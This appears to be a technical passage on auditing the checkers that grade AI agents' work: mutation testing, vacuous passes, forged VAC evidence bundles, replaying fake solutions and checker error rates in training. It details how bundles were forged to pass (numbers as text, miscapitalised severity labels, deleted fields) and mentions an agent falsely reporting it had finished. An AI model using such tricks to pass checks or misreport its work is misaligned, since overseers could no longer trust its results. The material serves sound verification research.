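An input change is a fair test only if the correct output depends on what changed. Li and colleagues checked this by running each workflow on different inputs. Every pair of inputs they compared gave different outputs in 2,984 tasks, as did 35 of 36 pairs in each of the other 16. They also varied one setting at a time in 2,400 tasks, and about 10% of the settings had no measurable effect on the output. If a tester changed only one of those settings, a correct program would appear to ignore its input.

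A task qualified only if the original workflow passed the checker and three fake solutions failed. The fakes replayed outputs from the public examples instead of computing anything.

| Output that the fake solution replays | Share of hidden output fields it got right |
|---|---|
| The most common public output | 34.3% |
| The output for the most similar public input | 38.0% |
| The public output closest to the hidden answer, chosen by looking at that answer | 44.3% |

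None of the fakes passed a complete task, because Li and colleagues discarded any task that a fake could solve. The result therefore doesn't show that the tasks resist other shortcuts. The shares do show that a score giving partial credit for each correct field would award these fakes a third or more of the points.

Qwen3.8-Max then attempted every task once and solved 685, or 22.8%. It left 2,781 executable programs, of which 1,591 (57%) gave the same output on different hidden inputs and 75 replayed a public output. A check that tested only whether a program runs would have accepted all of them. The count doesn't show whether the model was taking a shortcut, had misunderstood the task, or had run out of time and left a placeholder.

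Other programs responded to their inputs incorrectly. One task asked for a box with a snap-on lid, 16 mm high in the public example and 21 mm high in a hidden one. Seven of eight models produced flat plates only as high as the walls were thick. The files were valid 3D models, so a parser would have accepted them. In another task, Qwen3.8-Max's program passed all six public examples but crashed on a hidden input because it tried to convert an unfamiliar category name to a whole number. GPT-5.6 Sol's program for the same task accepted the name and passed.

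Li and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did best but solved only 20, and the others solved between two and six.

The project needs a reliable checker because it uses the accepted runs as training data, so a smaller model would train on any wrong program the checker accepted. Qwen3.8-Max produced 1,422 accepted runs over three attempts per task. Fine-tuning the smaller model on these runs raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 47.9% to 53.6%.

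### Auditing the SWR checker

The SWR checker requires exact agreement for whole numbers and categories, and allows a small tolerance for decimals. It uses a separate geometric comparison for the sixty tasks that produce three-dimensional shapes. Li and colleagues tested this checker in three rounds.

| Round | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, while they were still adjusting the checker | 0 of 28,808 | 0 of 7,065 |
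| New mutants, after they had frozen the checker | 3 of 800 | 6 of 400 |
| Blinded human review of 200 cases from the second round | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The calibration result makes the checker look best, mainly because the researchers used these cases to set its tolerances. For example, they gave audio and geographic data their own tolerances and made the geometric comparison stricter. The checker's final score on the same cases shows that the adjustments worked, but not how the checker handles errors the researchers didn't consider when adjusting it.

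Many of the mutants were also easy by design. In 9,260 of the wrong outputs, the researchers had changed a number by 1.01 to 10 times the permitted difference. Most of the correct outputs had numbers just inside the limit. Rejecting those wrong outputs and accepting these correct ones shows that the checker applies its tolerance correctly, but not that the tolerance is right. The checker also rejected all 9,901 mutants of a more demanding kind, which came from running the workflow with one input left at its public value to imitate a program that ignores a setting.

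For the second round, Li and colleagues froze the checker and drew 100 tasks, including two from each of the collection's 46 software groups. They also used new kinds of corruption, such as wrong units, contradictory fields and outputs spliced together from two runs. The checker wrongly accepted three outputs. Two were circuit results that differed from the reference by one unit, which was within the relative tolerance, and the third was a slightly slanted shape.

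All six false rejections involved shapes. Computers usually store a surface as a mesh of triangles, and there are many ways to divide the same surface. The checker rejected six meshes that used different triangles for an identical shape. The false-rejection rate was 25% for shapes but 1.5% overall, because shapes made up only 24 of the 400 correct outputs.

The program that generated the mutants also assigned the labels "correct" and "wrong" in that round, and such labels can be mistaken. In the third round, two people judged 200 of the cases without knowing the expected answers. After they settled their disagreements, their judgement differed from the generated label in four cases. Against the human labels, the checker made two errors of each kind.

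The review's 100 cases are too few to show whether the checker is worse than the second round suggested. The two false acceptances give a rate of 2%, much higher than the second round's 3 in 800, but they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%.

### What zero errors in n trials permits

A checker that has rejected every corrupted file so far may still accept the next one. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share p of some kind of mutant. The chance that it rejects n independent mutants of that kind is

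(1 − p)^n,

by the same reasoning that gave p^k for a wrong program passing k random inputs. To find the largest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were any higher, a run of n trials without an error would happen less than 5% of the time.

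| Trials without an error | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 28,808 | 0.0104% | 0.0104% |

If the checker rejects 20 out of 20 corrupted versions of totals.json, the tester can therefore rule out an error rate above about 14%, but not one of 10%. Each trial has to use a different mutant, because a deterministic checker always gives the same result for the same file.

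The bound applies only to mutants of the kind tested. For the SWR checker's calibration, it is about one error in 9,600. In the next round the checker accepted 3 of 800 mutants, 36 times that rate, because the new mutants were of other kinds. Strictly speaking, the bound didn't hold for the calibration cases either. It assumes nobody adjusted the checker until it passed them and the trials are independent, but many of these mutants came from the same workflows.

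Computing the bound separately for each kind of mutant also helps. Only 120 of the 28,808 calibration mutants were shapes taken from the wrong run, which gives a bound of 2.5% for that kind. Using the total makes the evidence about shapes look much stronger than it was.

### Errors that surface late or not at all

In a long task, an error can do damage many steps before anyone could notice it. This often happens with computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs through the screen, mouse, keyboard and command line. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked Kimi-K3 to place his usual order at a restaurant. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 and carried on. The error became visible only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

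To study such errors, the researchers joined short office and shopping tasks into long workflows in which one task's result feeds into the next. They ran each workflow correctly once and recorded every intermediate value and the final state. Checkers then tested individual steps and the end result.

Many of these checkers had the same weakness as Canedo's. Of the 135 final checkers for the short tasks, 76 used only values computed during the run, so they could test whether those values agreed with each other but not whether they were right. Suppose an agent misreads the order of 50 as 5 and reports north 75, south 80 and a grand total of 155. A checker that only adds the two regions will accept this. Hu and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing the intermediate values in each checker with the recorded correct ones, so that only the final outputs still came from the run under test.

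They then tested the checkers with mutants. To make each mutant, a program replaced one intermediate value with a wrong one, for example by shifting a date by a day or leaving out a fee, and ran the rest of the workflow with it. One round produced 17,857 mutants from 417 candidate workflows.

| What exposed the mutant | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A checker at a later step | 4,711 | 26% |
| The final checker | 823 | 5% |
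| Comparing the final outputs and stored data with the recorded ones | 6,394 | 36% |
| Nothing | 5,929 | 33% |

The checks caught about 40% of the mutants only at the end, and most of those only by comparing against the full recorded answer. In the median workflow, the checks caught 64% of the mutants. When the researchers left out both the correct recorded values and the final comparison, the median detection rate fell to zero.

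The third of mutants that went undetected did not change the final outputs or the stored data enough to differ from the recorded ones. Many may therefore be equivalent mutants, such as a wrong intermediate value that no later step used, rather than dangerous errors. Hu and colleagues leave them in the denominator, which makes 64% a conservative estimate. They kept the 327 workflows whose checks caught at least half the mutants, so the checks in a qualifying workflow could still miss up to half.

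The mutants also cover only some of the mistakes that agents make. The researchers examined 619 failed runs by six agents and traced 57% to errors in planning or in reading the situation, 24% to errors in how the agent ended the task, and 19% to errors in carrying out an action. Replacing a value imitates an agent that misreads a quantity, but not one that stops too early.

The real errors also stayed hidden for a long time, with a median of 17 steps between the mistake and the first clear sign of it. In 361 of the 602 runs where a sign appeared, it came at the last step.

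## Testing whether the checker can refuse

Corrupting an output shows whether the checker rejects that one error. A large checker can have a hundred or more refusals, which are places in its code where it rejects an artifact for a particular reason, and a handful of corrupted files will reach only a few of them. Some of the others may not work, and nobody is likely to notice in ordinary use, because a broken refusal only makes the checker accept more files.

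A vacuous pass occurs when a checker accepts an artifact without making the comparison it reports, as with the empty totals.json. This can happen without cheating. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a scoring fault can inflate a result even when the agent did nothing to exploit it.

### Vacuity in hardware verification

Engineers who verify computer chips have studied this problem for decades. They use model checking, which proves that a design meets its specification for every possible input. A typical specification is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A design that never sends a request meets this specification because no request goes ungranted. The proof is valid, but the engineers expected requests, so something is wrong.

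Ilan Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification at IBM, reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. They also observed that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the design's environment. Ball and Kupferman quote both findings in *Vacuity in Testing*. The 20% figure comes from one group's experience, not a controlled count.

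To detect a vacuous pass, the engineer makes the specification harder to satisfy and checks the design again. In logical notation the specification is

G(¬request ∨ F grant),

where G means "at every moment", ∨ means "or" and F means "now or later". Replacing "grant" with something that can never happen leaves

G(¬request),

or "there is never a request". If the design satisfies this too, the grants played no part in the first pass.

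Ball and Kupferman apply the idea to software tests. They treat a specification as a procedure that receives a program's input and output and returns true or false, which makes it a checker. A set of tests passes vacuously if some branch of the checker never runs. Suppose the checker for the orders has a branch for refunds, which appear as negative amounts. If no test file contains a refund, the tester can add one. But if the parser rejects negative amounts before they reach the branch, more tests won't help, and someone has to decide whether the parser or the branch is wrong.

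Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the documentation for a tool that verifies smart contracts, describes a rule that calls a deposit function and a transfer function with the same amount of money attached to each call. The deposit fails if the amount is zero, and the transfer fails if it isn't. No input can therefore reach the rule's final assertion, so the tool can't find a violation.

Ordinary software tests can have the same fault. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that looks for tests that pass even though their assertions never run, and reports 427 such tests in Java projects. In one, from the data-processing system Apache Flink, the assertions are inside an "if" block whose condition is always false.

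A comparison can also run and still miss errors because its inputs are poorly chosen. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of testing ReLU on random negative numbers. The correct output is then always zero, so a kernel that ignores its input and writes zeros will pass.

### Four faults in a repaired checker

Hill's study of VAC, the format for evidence about agents' results, examines vacuous passes in one checker. D'Erme forged a bundle with "null" in place of the evidence, so the checker had no verdicts to compare with the false headline number. It still printed a success message that included the words "declared results recomputed from artifacts". VAC copies the headline numbers of accepted bundles into a public registry, where readers could have seen the false one.

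Hill merged D'Erme's fix and then found four more ways to forge a bundle that the repaired checker would accept.

| What the forger does | Why the checker accepted it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a false headline number as text, "9999" in quotation marks | The comparison skipped every value that wasn't stored as a number | Compare text values too, and reject numbers written as text |
| Removes the check that recomputes a headline number from the manifest | The manifest only had to list at least one check, and a number without its own check passed if the same value appeared anywhere in the recomputed data | Reject the bundle if no check reads one of its evidence files |
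| Changes the capitalisation of a severity label | A label that the checker didn't recognise got a weight of zero | Reject unknown labels |
| Deletes the fields that identify the tasks, the prompt and the version of the test program | The comparison ran only if the evidence file contained the field | Treat a missing field as a mismatch |

The severity fault changed a score through ordinary arithmetic. The score is the weight of the failed test cases divided by the weight of all graded cases, where a critical case weighs 8, a high one 4 and a medium one 2. Hill's sample had two critical cases, one high and one medium. One critical case and the medium one had failed, so the score was

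(8 + 2) / (8 + 8 + 4 + 2) = 10/22 ≈ 0.4545.

If the forger writes "Critical" and "Med" instead of "critical" and "med" on the failed cases, both lose their weight and the score becomes

(0 + 0) / (8 + 0 + 4 + 0) = 0/12 = 0.

The bundle now shows a vulnerability score of zero, although its records still list the failures. When Hill found this, none of the project's tests contained the word "severity".

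Comparing the code with its specification would not have exposed this fault or the one with numbers written as text, because the specification allowed both. D'Erme had flagged the zero weight during the audit, but he counted the finding as refuted because the specification stated the rule.

The missing-field fault is easy to overlook because the comparison works whenever it runs. When Hill put wrong values in three of the fields, the checker rejected the bundle and gave a separate reason for each. When Hill deleted the same fields, the checker accepted the bundle. Whoever supplies the evidence file can therefore decide whether the comparison takes place. Hill cites a related fault from 2022 in cosign, a tool that verifies signed statements about software. When a user asked cosign to verify a statement of a particular type, it could report success even if no such statement existed, as long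 as some other statement had a valid signature.

When Hill applied the new rule about unread evidence files to the bundles already in the registry, it also rejected some from three of the five projects that supplied them. The unread files were reports, mostly text meant for people, such as documents stating how many planted defects an agent had fixed. According to Hill, the claims were true, but no check had compared them with the data.

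A check can also satisfy the rule by opening a file and ignoring most of it. Hill altered a value in the evidence behind 11 of the checks' file references, updating the hashes each time. Four of the altered bundles still passed. Three of those four had minor changes, such as a different format version number, but the fourth had a changed count of models that no check recomputed.

### Deleting one refusal at a time

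Hill had found these faults by hand, which gave no idea how many other refusals might be untested. To measure that, Hill applied mutation testing to the checker itself. A script goes through the refusals one at a time:

1. Make a copy of the checker and replace one refusal statement with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing.
2. Run the project's unit tests.
3. Run the copy on a valid bundle, which it must accept.
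4. Run it on the tampered bundles, which it must reject.

The tests kill the mutant if any of these steps gives the wrong result. Otherwise the mutant survives, which means a programmer could accidentally delete that refusal without any test failing.

For example, a small checker for totals.json might have three refusals: "wrong total", "not a number" and "missing region". The tester has two corrupted files, one with north as 121 and the other with north as the text "120" and south left out.

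| Refusal deleted | north 121, south 80 | north "120", no south |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejects: wrong total | Rejects: not a number, missing region |
| Wrong total | Accepts | Rejects: not a number, missing region |
| Not a number | Rejects: wrong total | Rejects: missing region |
| Missing region | Rejects: wrong total | Rejects: not a number |

Tests that record only whether the checker accepts or rejects a file kill the first mutant but miss the other two. The second file has two faults, so the checker still rejects it when a mutant removes either refusal. Tests that compare the full list of reasons for rejection kill all three mutants.

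Hill measured VAC's checker repeatedly as it developed.

| Stage | Refusals | Mutants killed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the four repairs | 112 | 37 | 33.0% |
| After the repairs, with a tampered bundle for each | 119 | 39 | 32.8% |
| After adding a test for each refusal that had survived | 119 | 112 | 94.1% |
| A later version with more refusals and tests | 143 | 143 | 100% |

At the start, 75 of the refusals, or two thirds, could be deleted without a test failing. Some of these may have been impossible for any bundle to trigger, so deleting them would do no harm. Probably few were, because Hill eventually found bundles that triggered all but three of the refusals in the later version. The table leaves out those three.

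Repairing the four faults blocked the four forgeries, but the tests still killed 37 of the original 112 mutants. The tests covered only two of the seven refusals that the repairs added.

Hill cites a report by Bilal and Mughal on a rental-search assistant whose 1,553 tests kept passing while users kept running into defects. One fault broke a form only in a live browser, and the developers shipped it twice because the test they added after the first fix didn't use a browser either.

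The rise to 94.1% is weaker evidence for testing every refusal than it appears, because much of it follows from how the tests were designed. Hill added 75 tests, each designed to fail if a particular refusal disappeared, and then measured how many tests failed when refusals disappeared. The result shows that the tests work as intended, but not how much better they are at finding other faults. It also can't be compared fairly with the four repairs, which took far less work and weren't meant to raise this score. Hill proposes choosing a different kind of mutation in advance, such as reversing comparisons or shifting limits, and measuring the same tests against it, but has not yet done so.

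There is better evidence that the measurement is useful on new code. After the score first properly reached 100%, at 131 of 131, Hill added support for another type of bundle, which added 12 refusals and lowered the score to 139 of 143. The score fell four times during the project, always because new refusals lacked enough tests, while the number of killed mutants never fell. An automated rule that required a score of at least 94% once blocked a change because Hill had added a comparison without testing it. The rule now requires 99%. A full run on 143 mutants took less than six minutes on an Apple M4 computer.

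All these figures are Hill's measurements of Hill's own checker. Hill also chose the mutations and owns every project in the registry, and D'Erme's audit is the only outside evidence. We therefore can't infer from these figures what share of refusals goes untested in other checkers.

### Why 16 tampered bundles killed only ten mutants

VAC already had a test meant to prove that its checker could reject bad bundles. The test ran the checker on 16 tampered bundles and required it to reject each one, and it had always passed. When Hill ran the 112 mutants against these bundles without the unit tests, the bundles killed only ten mutants, or 8.9%.

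They could not have killed more than 16. If the checker has a single reason to reject a bundle, deleting that refusal makes the bundle pass, and deleting any other changes nothing. If it has two or more reasons, no single deletion makes the bundle pass, as with the second corrupted totals.json. Each bundle can therefore kill at most one mutant, and n bundles can kill at most n. For 16 bundles and 112 refusals the limit is

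16/112 ≈ 14.3%.

In VAC, ten of the bundles killed one mutant each and six killed none.

The limit applies because the test recorded only whether the checker accepted or rejected each bundle. A tester can raise it by also comparing the checker's reasons or by adding bundles. Without the reasons, each added bundle can kill at most one more mutant, so testing all 112 refusals would take at least 112 bundles.

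### Refusals that nobody wrote

Deleting statements can reveal an untested refusal but not a missing one. For three of the four forgeries, Hill found refusals of the relevant type among the 75 survivors, so the measurement would have pointed to the right part of the code. The remaining forgery removed a check from the manifest. Deletion could not reveal this gap because the checker had no refusal for an evidence file that no check reads.

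The perfect score has the same limit. The version whose tests killed all 143 mutants still accepted D'Erme's bundle with a symbolic link to an outside file, because nobody had written a rule to refuse such links. D'Erme also found that the checker didn't compare most declared accuracy figures with the records of failed cases beside them. VAC's own valid bundle, which Hill used to show that the checker accepts honest evidence, declared accuracies of 0.66 and 0.9 for one series, but the records implied much lower values.

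Hill's script also misses some refusals. It looks only for statements that add a reason to the list of failures, but six places in the code reject a bundle in other ways, such as by raising an error.

Corrupting the artifacts instead of the checker can also miss flaws. Hill describes MASC, a 2022 study in which Ami and colleagues planted more than 20,000 examples of misused encryption in programs and ran nine detection tools on them, exposing 19 undocumented flaws in the tools. But one tool, CryptoGuard, had analysed only 871 of 2,515 mutants in Android apps, because it couldn't read apps whose code was split across several files. It also skipped any code whose package name contained "android.". A tool reports no misuse in code it hasn't read, and the researchers wrote that their mutation method had not detected these gaps.

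To find bad inputs that the checker fails to refuse, someone has to think of errors that its author did not. Hill suggests taking tampered samples from a published catalogue of attacks, and says that having an outsider build a bundle from their own work would be more useful than further tests by the author.

### A perfect score from tests that were already failing

Hill's first measurement after the four repairs gave a score of 119 out of 119. The true figure was 39.

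The new rule about unread evidence files correctly rejected two real bundles, but two unit tests still required the checker to accept them. Those tests failed even before the script deleted anything, so every test run ended with a non-zero exit code. The script counted a mutant as killed whenever that happened, and therefore recorded all 119 mutants as killed.

The script now runs the tests on the unmodified checker first and stops if any fail. PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, has long done the same.

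Hill records seven such failures in the study's own tools. In one run, all 16 tampered bundles appeared to be rejected, but each command had exited with code 127 because the checker never started. In a later run, every command exited with code 2 because Hill had given the wrong module path. The valid bundle also failed that time, which revealed the problem. Another script was supposed to tamper with a bundle but used the wrong filename and changed nothing. When the checker accepted the intact bundle, the result looked like a newly discovered fault.

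The script's count of refusals can also change without warning. When Hill moved four refusals into a shared function, the checker behaved the same, but the script counted one refusal statement instead of four. Deleting that statement disabled all four refusals. The tests killed this mutant, but a test of any one refusal would have been enough, so the other three no longer needed their own tests. The percentage of mutants killed would not have shown this loss, so the script now stops if the count differs from a number Hill recorded.

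### Controls and expected reasons

Given these failures, the first rule is that a valid artifact must pass before anyone interprets a rejection. It has to pass in the same run and on the same computer, because a checker can work on one computer and fail to start on another. The tester should also confirm that each corrupted file differs from the valid one.

The second rule is that each rejection must include the expected reason. Otherwise it could come from a crash or an unrelated error, as when the checker rejected the 14 tampered bundles because of side effects of changed line endings. Suppose a tester changes 120 to 121 in totals.json but leaves the old hash in the manifest. The checker rejects the file because the hash doesn't match, perhaps without reading the totals. The tester should update the hash in the test copy's manifest so that the wrong total is the only error. Several of VAC's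 new tests had to be rewritten because they relied on an outdated hash instead of the arithmetic they were supposed to test.

VAC's new tests compare the complete list of reasons for a refusal instead of searching for one expected phrase, because a search would also succeed if the corruption had caused other errors as well. To confirm that a sample tests one particular refusal, the tester can delete the rule that triggers it and run the sample again. If the checker now accepts the sample, no other rule catches that error.

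These rules make a test of the checker easier to interpret, but the samples may still differ from what agents deliver. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, tested its graders with recordings of people doing the tasks. It made three cases from each valid recording:

| Case | Required verdict |
|---|---|
| The full recording with the person's answer | Accept |
| The recording cut off just before the last required step, without an answer | Reject |
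| An empty recording with no actions and no answer | Reject |

The study's checkers accepted every full recording, and a language-model judge accepted 97.8%. Both rejected every empty one.

A person then reviewed 120 attempts by agents without seeing either verdict. The person accepted 34 of the 36 attempts that only the judge had passed, and 19 of the 24 that only the checkers had passed. The sample deliberately included many disagreements and came from an earlier version of the tasks, so these counts don't give an overall error rate. But they show that a checker can accept every valid recording of a person and still reject correct work by an agent.

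## Combining the checks in one procedure

Each check misses some faults that another catches, so a recipient who wants to rely on the agent's totals needs several. The procedure below combines the checks for the orders. It returns ACCEPT or REJECT, or NO VERDICT if the checker could not complete the check.

```
prepare()                        # before the agent starts
    write each claim as a condition that code can test
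    store the hash of orders.csv where the agent cannot change it
    fix and hash the checker, the reference program and the input generator

check(folder)
    if a required file is missing or orders.csv has a different hash:
        return REJECT (identity)
    if totals.json does not parse or does not fit the schema:
        return REJECT (form)
    if totals.json differs from reference(orders.csv):
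        return REJECT (delivered totals)
    draw a nonce and generate fresh inputs from it
    for each input, starting with orders.csv:
        run totals.py in a new folder that holds only the script and this input
        if it writes no valid result, or the result differs from reference(input):
            return REJECT (script)
    return ACCEPT

main(delivery)
    copy the delivery to a clean folder and make the copy read-only
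    approved = the hash of every file in the copy
    verdict = check(copy)
    if check(valid example) is not ACCEPT:
        verdict = NO VERDICT
    for each corrupted example:
        if check(example) is not REJECT for the expected reason:
            verdict = NO VERDICT
    if any file in the copy no longer matches approved:
        verdict = NO VERDICT
    record the hashes, nonce, environment, outputs, reasons and verdict

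use(copy)
    read the files and hash the bytes just read
    stop unless they match approved and the verdict is ACCEPT
```

The valid example is a delivery, for the same orders, that the recipient knows is correct. Each corrupted example is a copy of the valid one with one fault. The fresh inputs include a copy of orders.csv with the amount raised in one row, which the nonce selects. A crash or timeout in the checker itself also counts as NO VERDICT.

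### Why the steps come in this order

The recipient fixes the conditions before seeing the result, because afterwards it is easy to choose a test that the result will pass. Frost (2026), in *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors*, did this when comparing three implementations of ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a NIST standard that lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Before the final run, Frost listed which of 240 NIST test cases each implementation supported. Without that list, someone could have relabelled a case that crashed as "unsupported" and left it out of the score.

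On delivery, the checker hashes the files first because later steps could change them. Comparing totals.json with the reference needs only a parser, so it comes before running totals.py, which is slower and riskier. Each run starts in a new folder because if the delivered totals.json were already there and the script crashed, the checker would compare the old file with the reference and accept it. The run on orders.csv comes before the runs on fresh inputs because a failure there is the easiest to reproduce and explain.

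The record should let someone else repeat the check without the recipient's help. Frost asks reviewers to write their results to a new folder and recalculate the totals from the individual records instead of trusting the summary. The protocol allows timestamps, running times and folder names to differ between two runs, but requires software versions, input hashes and the outcome of each case to stay the same.

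### Why the files need a second hash

If someone edits totals.py after the recipient has approved it, the verdict no longer applies to the file that people run. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) cites a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger for the general idea and applies it to agents, which often read something in one step and act on it later.

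Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 multi-step tasks in settings such as banking and office work. In 56, the agent relied on information that could have changed since it was read. They labelled the tasks by hand and counted opportunities for an attack rather than actual attacks. Their automatic monitor detected only 25% of the vulnerable sequences, but combining the check and the action into one operation shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in a workplace chat environment.

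If a program hashes totals.py and then opens it again to run it, the file could change in between. It is safer to read the file into memory once, hash those bytes and run the same bytes.

The procedure also hashes the copy right after the tests, in case the tests changed it. But a script could alter a file during a run and restore it before the run ends, and the two hashes would still match. Making the copy read-only prevents this, as long as the script runs where it can't change that setting.

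### Six faults in the orders delivery

The table follows six faulty deliveries through the procedure. A dash means that the procedure had already rejected the delivery.

| Fault | Hash on arrival | Parser | totals.json against reference | Script on orders.csv | Script on fresh inputs | Hash before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| totals.json is cut off after "north" | Passes | Caught | – | – | – | – |
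| totals.json is left over from older orders | Passes | Passes | Caught | – | – | – |
| totals.py crashes, but the command returns exit code 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught | – | – |
| totals.py always writes 120 and 80 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught | – |
| Someone alters totals.py after approval | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| totals.py counts refunds as sales, and no test input has a refund | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

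The hash on arrival catches none of these, but it would catch an agent's edits to orders.csv, and it provides the value that the later hash must match.

In the leftover case, totals.py is correct and would pass every run, but the delivered totals.json is wrong, so the recipient has to check both files. In the crash case, totals.py fails but totals.json is correct, perhaps because an earlier version of the script wrote it. The checker catches the crash because no new result appears, whatever the exit code.

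The last script removes the minus sign from every amount, so a refund of 20 adds 20 to the total. It gives the right answer for any input without refunds. The generator produces no refunds, so running more of its inputs won't expose the error, and neither will the hashes or the corrupted examples. To catch it, someone has to realise that orders can include refunds and add some to the generator, and the reference program has to subtract them correctly.

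### How the errors combine

A delivery has to pass every check, so adding a check can only reduce false acceptances and can only increase false rejections. Suppose there are three checks, each of which accepts 20% of wrong deliveries and rejects 2% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

false acceptance = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

false rejection = 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

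The first figure is often too optimistic, because checks can share a cause of error. Suppose 5% of the wrong deliveries misread the amounts in the same way as the reference program, for example by taking "1,250" to mean 1.25. Any check that uses that reference will accept all of them. If each check still accepts 20% of wrong deliveries overall, it must accept 15/95, or about 15.8%, of the rest. Even if the checks err independently on the rest, the combined rate is

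0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%.

That is almost seven times the figure for independent errors, although each check is exactly as good as before.

| Number of checks | False acceptance, independent errors | False acceptance, shared misreading | False rejection, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 18.3% |

With the shared misreading, adding checks can't bring the rate below 5%, but each new check can reject more correct work. If each of ten checks falsely rejects 2% of correct deliveries, the combined rate is between 2%, if they all reject the same deliveries, and 20%, if no two reject the same one.

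Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges shared so many errors that together they carried about as much information as two independent votes. Ordinary programs can share errors too. Frost warns that a common component or misunderstanding could make implementations agree on a wrong result, and therefore compares each one with NIST's answers as well as with the others. For the orders, a second reference program written by someone working from the original request would probably be worth more than another check based on the first.

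### Three verdicts instead of two

Frost's study shows why a check that fails to complete needs its own verdict. Some of the NIST cases test whether an implementation can tell if a key is valid, and the right answer for an invalid key is "no". If the checker counted every crash as a "no", an implementation that crashed on every invalid key would pass all the invalid-key cases.

Frost accepts only specific error signals as a "no" and records any other crash or timeout as an error. In a test, a malformed response produced one error and no false "no". The separation isn't perfect, because liboqs, one of the three implementations, returns −1 both for an invalid key and for some other failures.

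The study also had to count cases that an implementation didn't support. Running 240 cases three times on each of three implementations gave 2,160 records, of which 1,650 were passes and 510 were for cases that the Go implementation's public interface couldn't run. Frost reports both numbers, because reporting only 1,650 out of 2,160 would make Go look faulty, and leaving out the 510 would hide how much went untested.

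Even a few missing cases can matter. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a model solves 334 of 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

A crash in the artifact is harder to classify. If totals.py crashes on an input that the reference program handles under the same limits, the fault is usually in the script, and REJECT is right. But the computer may have stopped the script for using slightly too much memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under strict resource limits and 0.5% without limits.

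Tripling the limits cut those errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources let agents use methods that were impossible before, and the success rate rose by almost four percentage points. A recipient can therefore rerun a script with somewhat more memory to rule out an accidental crash, but removing the limit may change what the test measures.

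### What each verdict costs in use

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) scores programs that decide whether other programs meet a specification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the points for right and wrong answers. An answer of "unknown" scores zero under the 2024 rules, which Beyer lists in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* counts crashes, timeouts and running out of memory as "unknown".

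| Answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program meets the specification | +2 | −32 |
| The program violates the specification | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an entrant has probability q of being right when it reports that a program meets its specification. Its expected score is

2q − 32(1 − q),

which is above zero only if q is greater than 32/34, or about 94%. Reporting a violation has the same threshold, since 16/17 is the same fraction. An entrant that is only 90% sure does better to answer "unknown".

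The recipient of the orders can set a threshold in the same way. Suppose a wrong total costs $1,000 if someone uses it, and a person can review a delivery for $20 and find any error in it. Review is then worth its cost if more than 2% of the accepted deliveries are wrong. Suppose also that the three checks above are run on 1,000 deliveries, half of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the checks accept about 471 correct deliveries and 4 wrong ones, so 0.8% are wrong and review costs more than it saves. With the shared misreading, they accept 27 wrong ones, or 5.4%, which is enough to justify the cost of review.

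NO VERDICT should prevent the recipient from using the files, just as REJECT does. After REJECT, the agent needs to correct its work, whereas after NO VERDICT, someone needs to repair the checker or run it again. If the checker crashes but reports REJECT, the agent may start changing files that were already correct.

### What each verdict costs in training

A checker's errors can have larger effects when developers use it to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a question and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

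If a is the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, a correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − r.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that wrong answers disappear if J is above zero and become dominant if it is below zero. There is no learning when J is exactly zero. The paper's experiments on programming tasks with artificial random errors reproduced this boundary.

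As long as J is positive, random errors mainly slow the learning down, but false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that when J was 0.3 in these experiments, the final score was 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. False rejections still lower the score. In another study they cite, correcting the natural false rejections of a rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

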